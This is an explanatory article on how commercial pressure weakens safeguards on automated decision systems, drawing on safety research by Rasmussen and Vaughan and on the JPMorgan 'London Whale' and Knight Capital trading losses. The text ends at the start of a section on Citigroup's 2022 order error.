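# How commercial pressure has weakened safeguards on automated decision systems

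## What safeguards on automated decisions are, and how commercial pressure reaches them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps make, a decision about a person, a transaction or a machine. Banks use these systems to approve loans and card payments, brokers use them to send orders to stock exchanges, and social media companies use them to remove posts and advertisements. Aircraft makers build them into flight controls. The software may be a short list of rules or a large AI model. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, counts a system if it assists or replaces human judgement. A program that estimates the probability of fraud in a payment therefore counts, even if an official makes the final decision, but a program that adds up published prices does not.

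California's privacy regulations, in force since 1 January 2026 under the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), use a narrower definition, covering only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The Canadian definition is more useful for a study of safeguards, because a human reviewer is one of the safeguards a firm can remove.

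A safeguard is a rule, limit, review step or alarm meant to stop an automated system from acting harmfully, or to catch it when it does. Safeguards cost money because they slow transactions, turn customers away and require staff who bring in no revenue, so managers have a standing reason to weaken them. A safeguard erodes when a firm removes, relaxes or ignores it, or exempts cases from it. Between 2007 and 2026, disputes over such erosion arose in mortgage lending, securities trading, aircraft design, government-backed loans, online advertising, content moderation and the release of AI models.

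### The main kinds of safeguard

A hard limit automatically blocks an action that passes a set value, while a soft limit only warns or reports and leaves a person to decide whether to stop. Hospital infusion pumps can use both. The hospital loads a library of permitted doses into its pumps, and Michelle Mandrack of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices explains in *TJC Offers Tips to Boost Smart Infusion Pump Safety* that a dose outside the range can trigger either a hard stop, which prevents the infusion from going ahead as entered, or a soft stop, which the nurse can override.

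FINRA, the body that supervises brokers in the United States, requires hard blocks on certain bond orders. In *Market Access Controls*, its examiners describe firms that had instead installed soft blocks, which showed a warning but still let the order through. Because soft blocks depend on whoever answers the warning, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends written steps for staff to follow, a recorded reason for every order they release, and a supervisor who checks the reasons separately.

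Many systems give each case a score or estimated probability, and the firm has to choose the threshold at which the system blocks, flags or lets through a case. An email spam filter hides genuine messages if its threshold is too low (false positives, or harmless cases wrongly blocked) and delivers scams if it is too high (false negatives, or harmful cases wrongly let through). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better predictions reduce both. Software often starts from a default of 50%, which *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes as most likely wrong for the task at hand. Its example is a lender for whom accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. That lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default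 exceeds one in six, or about 17%.

Human review puts a person between the software's output and the final decision, as when a loan officer reads the file before confirming a refusal. Review can be a formality. The California regulations, quoted in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* by the law firm Faegre Drinker, count human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Even a qualified reviewer may come to trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. The EU's AI Act addresses it in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*).

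An independent check is a review by people whose pay, budget and superiors do not depend on the business they review. A house buyer pays for one by hiring a surveyor instead of relying on the seller's. NASA's experience shows how hard independence is to keep. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it oversaw. That arrangement was still in place when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. An outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected too rarely to make up for the lack of independence elsewhere.

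The last kind of safeguard is a way to stop the system. Article 14 describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Reaching a safe state can be hard. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight, and a trading program that halts halfway may leave its owner holding shares that nobody meant to buy.

### Five routes of erosion

A firm can weaken any of these safeguards without abolishing it. It can raise the limit, change how it measures risk, remove a review step, exempt valuable customers, or never connect the control to the system.

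Raising the limit is the most visible of these, and a limit offers no protection if it is too high for any plausible order to reach. The increase often begins as a temporary measure for a busy day or an important client, and then nobody reverses it. FINRA has found firms that had no adequate procedure for returning temporary limits to their earlier values, and firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business from the start.

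A firm can make a risk limit easier to meet without raising it, by changing how it measures risk. Suppose a trading desk has a limit of 100 and its positions measure 120. If a new formula puts the same positions at 80, the desk is no longer in breach, even though it has sold nothing. JPMorgan's change of risk model in 2012 is the best-known case. Outsiders find such a change hard to judge because the new formula may be better.

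When a firm removes a review step, as Countrywide did in its fast mortgage process, it immediately saves on salaries and cuts days of waiting. Any losses come later, and often someone else bears them.

An exemption is a rule that spares certain customers, products or transactions from a safeguard. Firms have an obvious motive to exempt the customers who bring in the most money, whose bad transactions may also do the most damage. Brokers have exempted types of order as well as clients. FINRA found that some firms left certain aggressively priced orders out of their price controls, although these are the orders a price control is most likely to catch.

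In the last route, no one decides to weaken a safeguard. A firm builds a control for one system, launches another, and does not extend the control to it. Some of the brokers FINRA examined had complied with the rule at first, then added trading venues without controls. Others relied on a vendor's tools without finding out how they worked. Omitting the control saves engineering time before a launch, and the gap may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

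### Why loosening can pay

The loss-bearer is whoever pays when a system's decision turns out badly, and may not be the firm that made it. A small model with invented numbers shows how much it matters who bears the loss.

Suppose a case is bad with probability *p*. Letting it through earns the firm a margin *m*, whether or not it turns out badly. A bad case does harm *H*, of which the firm bears a share *s* and other people bear the rest. The firm's expected loss from letting the case through is *p* × *s* × *H*, so a firm that cares only about its own money blocks the case when *psH* exceeds *m*. Its threshold is therefore

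*p\** = *m* / (*sH*).

As an illustration, take a margin of 10 and a harm of 100.

| Share of the harm the firm bears (*s*) | Firm's loss from a bad case (*sH*) | Threshold for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.105 | 10.5 | about 95% |

The software, customers and harm are the same in every row, and only the firm's share of the loss changes. At a share of 0.2, the firm lets through a case with a 40% chance of being bad because it earns 10 and expects to lose 8, while everyone else expects to lose 32. Once the share falls to 0.1, even a case that is certain to be bad costs the firm no more than it earns, so the firm has no financial reason to block anything.

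The formula is a special case of a result in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. For any decision between two options, Elkan derives the best threshold from how much more it costs to block a harmless case than to let it through, and how much more it costs to let a harmful case through than to block it. The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of both. In the example, blocking a harmless case forgoes *m*, and letting a harmful one through costs *sH* − *m*. The sum is *sH*, so the threshold is again *m*/(*sH*).

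The model leaves out several factors. Reputation, legal penalties and conscience all make a firm behave as if it bore a larger share of the harm. The cost of false positives raises the threshold. If blocking a harmless case also drives away a customer worth *c*, the threshold becomes (*m* + *c*)/(*sH* + *c*), and with *c* at 5 a firm that bears all the harm should block at about 14% instead of 10%. The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the margin, while another department absorbs the losses, bears a smaller share of the harm than the firm does. Finally, someone has to estimate *p*, and a firm that persuades itself that *p* is low can let more cases through without changing its threshold.

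### Erosion that nobody decides on

The formula describes a firm that knows the odds and chooses. Two older accounts, both based on engineering accidents, describe how safeguards erode without anyone making that choice.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He described an organisation's daily work as movement inside a space with three edges. Past one edge the organisation fails economically, past another the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Because managers push for lower costs and staff look for less effort, the work moves away from the first two edges and, over time, towards the third.

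Backup safeguards make the drift harder to see. Where several defences overlap, breaching one has no visible effect, so the person responsible learns nothing from it. How far that person can go before causing an accident also depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other defences. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrügge in 1987. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedule. Each saved money or time in its own area, and none could see the combined effect. He concluded that defences in such systems are likely to weaken systematically while pressure to cut costs dominates, and that if one trigger had not set off the accident, another probably would have.

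Rasmussen's evidence was a set of accident inquiries, including those into Bhopal and Chernobyl, and his model is a diagram without measured quantities. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The result shows that his account is internally consistent, but because the simulation is built on his assumptions, it cannot test whether real firms behave that way.

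Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster concerns how people interpret evidence. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) reported that the engineers who opposed the final launch had repeatedly recommended flying in earlier years, despite damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The managers had followed every launch rule. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, because the presidential commission had described managers who overrode their engineers to keep to a schedule, but she changed her mind after reading archive documents.

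She called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers first saw the damage as a sign of danger, because they had not expected any from the design. They analysed it, concluded that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed, and formally reclassified the damage as acceptable. That decision set the standard for the next flight, and later evidence did little to change it. Undamaged flights followed damaged ones, which suggested that the repairs had worked. The worst damage yet came after a launch in unusual cold in January 1985, but engineers thought such weather unlikely to return. By the middle of that year erosion appeared on every flight, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that they understood it.

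Commercial pressure, or something close to it, can weaken a safeguard by putting the burden of proof on the people who want a delay. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, so funding depended on the flight schedule. Vaughan found that as long as the existing data showed that the boosters were safe, engineers could not interrupt the schedule to test why the seals were behaving as they did. They therefore could not collect the numbers they needed to justify a delay.

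Vaughan's verdict was "mistake, not misconduct", but the older reading survives. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published for the fortieth anniversary, still describes the contractor's managers as overruling their engineers under pressure from NASA. The disagreement matters whenever a safeguard erodes, because a deliberate trade of safety for revenue and a slow slide can have the same result. Internal documents can sometimes show which happened. A deliberate trade may leave a memo that weighs revenue against harm, whereas normalisation leaves sincere approvals that each looked reasonable at the time.

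### When loosening is justified

Weakening a safeguard can be right, because strict safeguards also do harm. A fraud filter that blocks honest payments leaves travellers and shoppers unable to pay. In Elkan's example, a bank is liable for fraud, earns 2% on a legitimate purchase, loses $20 in goodwill when it refuses one, and gains $20 when it stops a fraudulent one. The bank should then refuse a $1,000 purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $100 purchase only when it exceeds about 15%. A bank that raised its threshold for $100 purchases from 4% to 15% would be correcting an error, even though more fraud would get through.

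Safeguards that are too strict can also make a system less safe. Nurses who meet constant false alarms find ways around the pump, and *Safe Use of Smart Pumps*, from Hospital Prescriber's Letter, advises hospitals to study the alerts that staff override and to reset limits where necessary to avoid dangerous workarounds. Rasmussen similarly argued that organisations may be safer working close to a visible boundary than demanding a wide margin that wears away unpredictably under pressure. Regulators also accept some loosening. FINRA includes temporary increases in credit limits among its examples of effective practice, provided that the firm has a process for requesting, approving and documenting each increase and for restoring the original limit.

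## JPMorgan's trading limits, 2012: changing the measure of risk

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives that a small group in its London office had traded. The press called one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his positions were large enough to move the market. People chose the trades, but automated risk software estimated how much the portfolio might lose and compared the result with a set of limits. Its output determined how much the traders could hold, and in January 2012 the bank changed how it calculated one of the main figures.

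The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in March 2013 after reading the bank's emails, listening to recorded calls and interviewing staff. Its fifth chapter covers the risk limits. Two months earlier, the bank had published an account by a task force of its managers. The two accounts largely agree on what went wrong with the risk model, but the subcommittee is much harsher about motives and senior management.

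### The portfolio and its limits

The traders worked for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that JPMorgan had not lent out, mostly in fairly safe bonds. The office also ran a much smaller Synthetic Credit Portfolio. The bank described it as a hedge, meaning it was supposed to gain when companies got into financial trouble, offsetting losses elsewhere in the bank.

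The portfolio consisted of credit derivatives. In the simplest kind, a credit default swap, the buyer of protection pays a regular premium and the seller pays out if a named company defaults on its debt. Many of the CIO's contracts covered an index of a hundred or more companies. When investors think default is more likely, the premium on new contracts, known as the spread, rises, so existing buyers gain and sellers lose. Neither has to own the underlying debt, so positions can grow very large without much money changing hands upfront.

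The CIO tracked the risk with five measures:

- **Value at risk (VaR)** estimates the loss a portfolio should not exceed over a set period, with a stated probability. JPMorgan's figure was for one day at 95%, so losses should exceed it on about one trading day in twenty.
- **CS01** is the gain or loss if every spread widens by one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point.
- **CSW10%** is the gain or loss if every spread widens by a tenth of its current level.
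- **Stress loss limits** cap the loss the portfolio would suffer in an imagined market crisis.
- **Stop-loss advisories** flag actual losses that pass a set amount over a given number of days.

All five worked as soft limits, so a breach generated a report but did not block a trade.

A common way to calculate VaR is to take each day's price changes over the past year, apply them to today's positions, and find the loss that only 5% of those days would have exceeded. The result depends on how the software models past price changes, which matters when a product trades rarely and has few reliable prices. The calculation also doesn't account for a trader owning so much of a product that selling it would drive down the price, because the past year's prices don't reflect that effect.

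### January 2012

At the end of 2011, as JPMorgan prepared for stricter capital rules, senior managers ordered the CIO to cut its risk-weighted assets. Regulators calculate these by multiplying each asset's value by a factor for its riskiness, and a bank must fund a set percentage of the total with its shareholders' money. A lower total leaves the bank more capital for other uses.

The office could have complied by closing positions, but Iksil estimated that this would cost more than $500 million, so the traders looked for a cheaper way. They kept the protection they had bought, and sold a great deal more against it, expecting the two sides to offset each other. The portfolio grew from about $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March, measured by the net value of the debt the contracts covered. By then it stood to lose money if companies got into trouble, so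 it no longer hedged the bank's other risks.

The growth soon raised VaR. On 19 January the bank exceeded its bank-wide VaR limit of $125 million for the fourth day in a row, mainly because of the CIO. The notice to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and other senior managers identified this cause and said the CIO had a better model awaiting approval, which would cut its VaR by about 44%. On 23 January Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the limit to $140 million until the end of the month.

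An analyst in the CIO had been developing the new model since 2011. The bank's Model Review Group, which was outside the CIO, had to approve it, and CIO staff pressed the group to finish in January. The reviewers knew that the CIO ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets, and they did only limited testing against past results. They approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, but it never did. The bank's task force concluded that the pressure had probably sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws.

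When the new model came into use on 27 January, the CIO's measured VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the office had not reduced its positions. Nobody lowered the VaR limit to match the new model's lower figures, and the traders kept buying.

### What halving the measure allowed

Suppose that VaR grows in proportion to the size of a portfolio, and that each $1 billion of positions adds an amount *v* to it. Under a limit *L*, the largest permitted position, in billions of dollars, is

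*N* = *L* / *v*.

If a new model halves *v* while *L* stays fixed, *N* doubles. For example, with a hypothetical limit of $100 million and a *v* of $1 million, the traders can hold $100 billion. If the new model reduces *v* to $0.5 million, they can hold $200 billion of the same contracts under the same limit. To keep the permitted position unchanged, the bank would have to multiply the limit by the ratio of the new *v* to the old one, cutting it to $50 million in this example.

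JPMorgan had a stricter procedure for the much smaller of the two loosenings in January. Raising the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million gave traders 12% more room, but it needed the chief executive's approval and expired after about a week. The new model gave the CIO roughly 100% more room under its own limit, with no expiry date, and it passed as a technical improvement. The 100% figure is only a rough guide, because some positions in a real portfolio offset others, so risk does not rise in exact proportion to size.

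### The errors in the spreadsheet

After the losses became public, the bank's task force found that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. The analyst who built it had never developed a VaR model before and had little support. Shortly before approval, the model's reviewers had discovered that one pricing step used a program written inside the CIO, which they had never examined, instead of the approved commercial software they had assumed. They accepted the program after a brief check.

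The best-known error was in a formula that measured how much a rate had changed from one day to the next. The analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every result. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, the formula gave a relative change of about 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Prices therefore looked half as volatile as they were, which lowered VaR.

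Although this error and the fall in VaR both involve a factor of two, some of the fall may have come from the model's design. The task force could not tell whether the error affected every instrument, and thought that other effects might have offset part of it.

In April 2012 the bank told investors that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, without mentioning that it had changed the method. In May it went back to the old model. The corrected figure was $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* noted concerns that the bank's disclosure of the change, which securities law covers, had not given investors an adequate picture of its risks.

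### Warnings from the other measures

Changing VaR did not affect the other four measures. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and advisories between January and the end of April 2012, including breaches on all five measures. By April, the portfolio's CS01 was more than eleven times its limit.

CIO risk managers responded mostly by questioning the measures. They reasonably objected that CS01 assumes every spread widens by the same amount, although the spreads of financially weak companies usually move much more than those of sound ones. That makes CS01 a poor guide to a portfolio that holds opposing positions in the two groups. This flaw justified replacing the limit with a better one, but the office kept the limit and breached it for months.

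Another warning came from the Comprehensive Risk Measure, a separate calculation that regulators had introduced to set capital for portfolios of this kind. It estimates the annual loss that a portfolio should exceed in only one year out of a thousand. Around the start of March, the estimate was $6.3 billion, two to three times the earlier results. A senior CIO risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

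The subcommittee slightly overstated the case when it treated the match between the projection and the actual loss as proof that the projection was accurate. The measure was an estimate of losses in an extreme case, so by that measure the CIO had suffered a loss that should almost never happen. Either the office was extraordinarily unlucky or even this measure was too low. Staff still had good reason to investigate the result, because it had more than doubled in weeks while the portfolio was growing very quickly. Instead, they assumed the calculation was wrong.

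Their responses fit both older accounts of how safeguards erode. As in Rasmussen's overlapping defences, a single breach had no visible consequence. As with the O-rings that Vaughan studied, each explanation for a reading made the next explanation easier to accept. The trading stopped because Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, told the traders to stop on 23 March, not because a limit forced them to.

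### The same products in two parts of one bank

JPMorgan's Investment Bank traded many of the same credit derivatives as the CIO, but it had concentration limits, which cap how much of one product a desk may hold. The CIO had only limits for the office as a whole, which covered a risky derivatives portfolio together with hundreds of billions of dollars in bonds.

A concentration limit suited this danger better than VaR did. It is based on the number of contracts held, so changing the risk model can't make a position look smaller, and it guards against a position becoming too large to sell. JPMorgan's managers understood the products and already had such a limit, but they had not extended it to the CIO, whose official job was to invest deposits cautiously. Brokers made a similar omission when they added trading venues without connecting their controls.

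The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, had noticed the gap. After an examination in 2010, it asked the CIO to document its investment policies and limits better. According to an examiner's email that the subcommittee published, Drew objected that senior managers knew what the CIO was doing and that it had little need for more limits or reports. The OCC did not make sure that the bank acted on the request.

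The two parts of the bank also valued the products differently. The Investment Bank used prices near the middle of the range dealers quoted, as the CIO had done until January. The CIO's traders then began choosing prices nearer the favourable end, which made their losses look smaller. As a result, the bank reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million in July. The practice also weakened the risk system, because banks usually test a VaR model by comparing its estimates with the losses traders report.

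### Why the regulator did not act

The OCC had dozens of examiners stationed at JPMorgan, and the bank sent them regular risk reports that recorded the CIO's breaches. The bank had also told them about the VaR breach in January and the model that would end it. The subcommittee found that the examiners did not ask about the breaches or question why a model would cut measured risk by almost half. They began to investigate only in April, after newspapers reported on the trades.

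The OCC did not follow up on the breaches partly because they appeared in routine reports covering the whole bank, and it had no rule requiring follow-up on a large or lasting breach. Its examiners also regarded the CIO as a conservative investor, and the derivatives were a small part of what it managed.

The bank made its supervisor's job harder. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades* reported that the subcommittee accused the bank of leaving out data on the portfolio's growing size, complexity and losses. Early in 2012 Dimon also stopped sending the OCC the Investment Bank's daily profit and loss figures because he thought them "too much information". The chief financial officer restored them within a week. The figures would not have revealed the CIO's losses, since they covered a different part of the bank, but the episode suggests that the bank was reluctant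 to share information with its supervisor at the time.

The OCC told the Los Angeles Times that the bank had misinformed it and that its own supervision had fallen short. Both can be true, because missing data explains why examiners did not know the size of the losses, but not why they ignored the breach reports they had. The Federal Reserve supervised JPMorgan's parent company, and its inspector general called for the Fed to improve its supervision too. In a review summarised in beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes*, the inspector general also said that the losses had exposed weaknesses in the bank's governance, risk management and internal controls.

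### The case for the new model

JPMorgan's defence of the model change has some substance. CIO staff believed the old model overstated the portfolio's risk, and they had started work on a replacement months before the January breach. If they were right, the old model made the limit stricter than the bank intended, and the new one would have corrected that. Banks also have to update their models as products and rules change, and a ban on any change that lowers measured risk would prevent them from fixing models known to overstate it.

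The early start is good evidence that the analysts sincerely believed the old model was too cautious. It is weaker evidence about the approval, which was given under pressure from an office in breach of its limit, days before a temporary increase was due to expire. The reviewers had also done little to test the analysts' belief. Even if the new model had been sound, someone should have asked the bank's managers, who had set the limit using the old scale, whether they wanted the CIO to hold twice as much.

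Later losses are strong evidence against the claim that the old model was too cautious. On 10 April alone the CIO recorded a loss of about $400 million, roughly six times the average VaR the bank had reported for the first quarter and three times the corrected average. Some of that loss may have built up earlier, while the traders were using favourable prices, so it is an imperfect measure of one day's risk. Neither model allowed for the difficulty of selling such a large position once the rest of the market knew about it.

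The bank acknowledged failings in the CIO's conduct. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published in July, called the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems "poor" and said that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. In January 2013, the bank said that Dimon bore, and had accepted, ultimate responsibility, and that he had responded forcefully once he understood how serious the problem was (ABF Journal, 2013). The board halved his pay for 2012. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that senior managers had made mistakes but had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead anyone. Dimon had dismissed the first press reports as "a tempest in a teapot", but later told Congress that he had been "dead wrong".

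Critics doubted that the bank could investigate its own chief executive. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the task force's final report an inside job and pointed out that its view of Dimon matched the conclusions he had already reached about himself. The task force had outside lawyers and reported its progress to a board committee, but it was not an independent check in the sense used here, because its members were managers who worked under Dimon. Its findings on the spreadsheets and the rushed review are more credible than its view of what Dimon should have noticed, because they embarrassed the bank and the Senate's investigators broadly accepted them. Dimon had personally approved the higher limit after reading a notice that named the CIO as the cause, but Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said that most of the problems had not reached the top of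 the bank.

JPMorgan's own shareholders bore nearly all of the trading loss, so the case does not fit the simple model in which a firm loosens a safeguard because others will bear the loss. The bank also paid about $920 million to settle with American and British regulators in September 2013. Deposit insurance put taxpayers at some risk, but the bank earned more than $21 billion in 2012 despite the trading loss and was in no danger of failing. Within the firm, however, the CIO could meet its target for risk-weighted assets and avoid booking a $500 million loss straight away, while any losses from a larger portfolio would fall on the whole company. Those involved bore more of the loss only afterwards, when JPMorgan took back more than $100 million of their pay.

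### The subcommittee's recommendations

The subcommittee recommended that regulators track and investigate trading that causes large or lasting breaches of risk limits. It also wanted banks to disclose any new model that substantially lowers a portfolio's measured risk or required capital, and regulators to investigate each one. A bank could still adopt a better model under that rule. In January 2012, the rule would have required the OCC to investigate why the CIO's VaR was about to fall by 44% during a breach.

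By early 2013, JPMorgan had changed its VaR formula for the credit derivatives again. It was at least the fourth formula the bank had used for them since January 2012, according to a news report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. This time the bank told investors about the change and gave its reason, consistency with similar products in its corporate and investment bank. It said the effect on the average VaR of the businesses concerned was insignificant.

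## Knight Capital, 2012, and Citigroup, 2022: order controls that warned but did not stop

JPMorgan's traders breached their soft limits for months before a manager told them to stop, but a faulty program that sends orders to a stock exchange can build up a position worth billions in minutes. A warning then helps only if someone reads it and acts almost at once. The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million to such a program on 1 August 2012. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London mistyped an order, clicked past hundreds of warnings and sent $189 billion of unintended sell orders to a trading algorithm. Both firms already used automatic stops elsewhere in their business.

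### The market access rule

Investors reach a stock exchange through a broker that is a member. By 2010 some brokers let hedge funds and other clients send orders that carried the broker's identity but bypassed its systems. In the most extreme form, called naked access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. Clients could trade faster and brokers could compete for more business, but the broker remained legally responsible for every trade.

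The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, banned naked access in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a program that malfunctions while sending 1,000 orders a second. If each order is for 300 shares at $20 each and staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

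The rule requires a broker to run automated checks before an order reaches the market. The checks must block orders that would exceed the credit threshold the broker sets for each customer or the capital threshold it sets for its own trading as a whole. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must control the checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

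During the consultation, one respondent suggested that brokers should count only completed trades towards the thresholds. The SEC insisted on counting orders as they are sent, because losses can build up too quickly for a later check to help. But it accepted that some strategies complete only a small fraction of their orders, so a broker may use a risk model to discount outstanding orders, provided it keeps checking the model's accuracy. That leaves some room for the kind of change JPMorgan made to its risk model.

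The rule requires hard limits but lets each firm set the numbers. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. A broker may raise a threshold after it has blocked an order, but must follow its supervisory procedures and record the reasons. The SEC's staff also ruled out "chase and cancel" systems, which let an excessive order reach the exchange and then try to withdraw it.

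### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. Knight wanted its customers to take part, so it had to update its software by then. The launch was only four weeks after the approval, though Knight may have started work earlier.

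The main account of what followed is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The update affected a router, a program that took a large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it filled the whole amount. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if switched on.

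For the new programme, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once activated Power Peg. It meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start the new code instead. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. That server would still run Power Peg whenever it received a flagged order.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

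At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

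Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion, which were shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

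### The missing controls

Knight did not require a second technician to check that the new code was on every server, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing software. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

The 97 emails also contained information that could have prevented it, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

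The unwanted shares collected in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At a steady rate of growth, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. At that rate, even a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the router after about three and a half minutes if Knight had connected it to a control that could block orders.

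Knight relied instead on people watching a monitor. Senior staff saw the account filling up as soon as the market opened, but the monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened. It had no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

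The SEC noted in a footnote that one of Knight's trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. As with JPMorgan's concentration limits, one part of the firm already had the type of control that another part needed.

The yearly review and certification did not reveal the gap. Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required certification that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls were adequate. Correct wording would not have helped, because the reviews behind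 the certificate had never examined the risk of a router malfunction.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved but did not investigate whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### How far commercial pressure explains Knight's loss

Knight was working to a commercial deadline with controls it had not built properly. But the SEC did not report that anyone had asked for more time, that a manager had refused a control to save money, or that the firm had estimated what a late start would cost. Its findings therefore do not establish that Knight decided to sacrifice safety for revenue. Knight also took the precaution of installing the code in stages, though it did this poorly.

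A settlement order is limited evidence about motives, because the SEC only had to show that the controls fell short. The SEC called the violations willful, but explained that in securities law this means the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The SEC published no internal correspondence like the JPMorgan emails the Senate released. Such correspondence might have shown whether anyone had weighed the cost of better controls.

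Knight bore nearly all of the loss itself, so it would have had a strong financial reason to pay for a second technician if it had recognised the risk. Rasmussen's account of drift fits the case better than a calculated gamble does. Leaving Power Peg on the servers in 2003 and skipping a retest in 2005 each saved a little work, and neither decision had a visible effect until Knight reused the flag and missed one server.

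Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that exchanges had already brought their own cases, including one in December 2011.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years after Knight's loss, Citigroup's London business made a mistake that tested hard and soft limits on the same order. Two regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

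The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had separate fields for the value of the basket and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created a basket worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the total multiplied 58 million by −1 instead of by the price. It displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right amount for a sale. Other fields showed the basket's actual value, but the trader did not check them.

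The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the basket.

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
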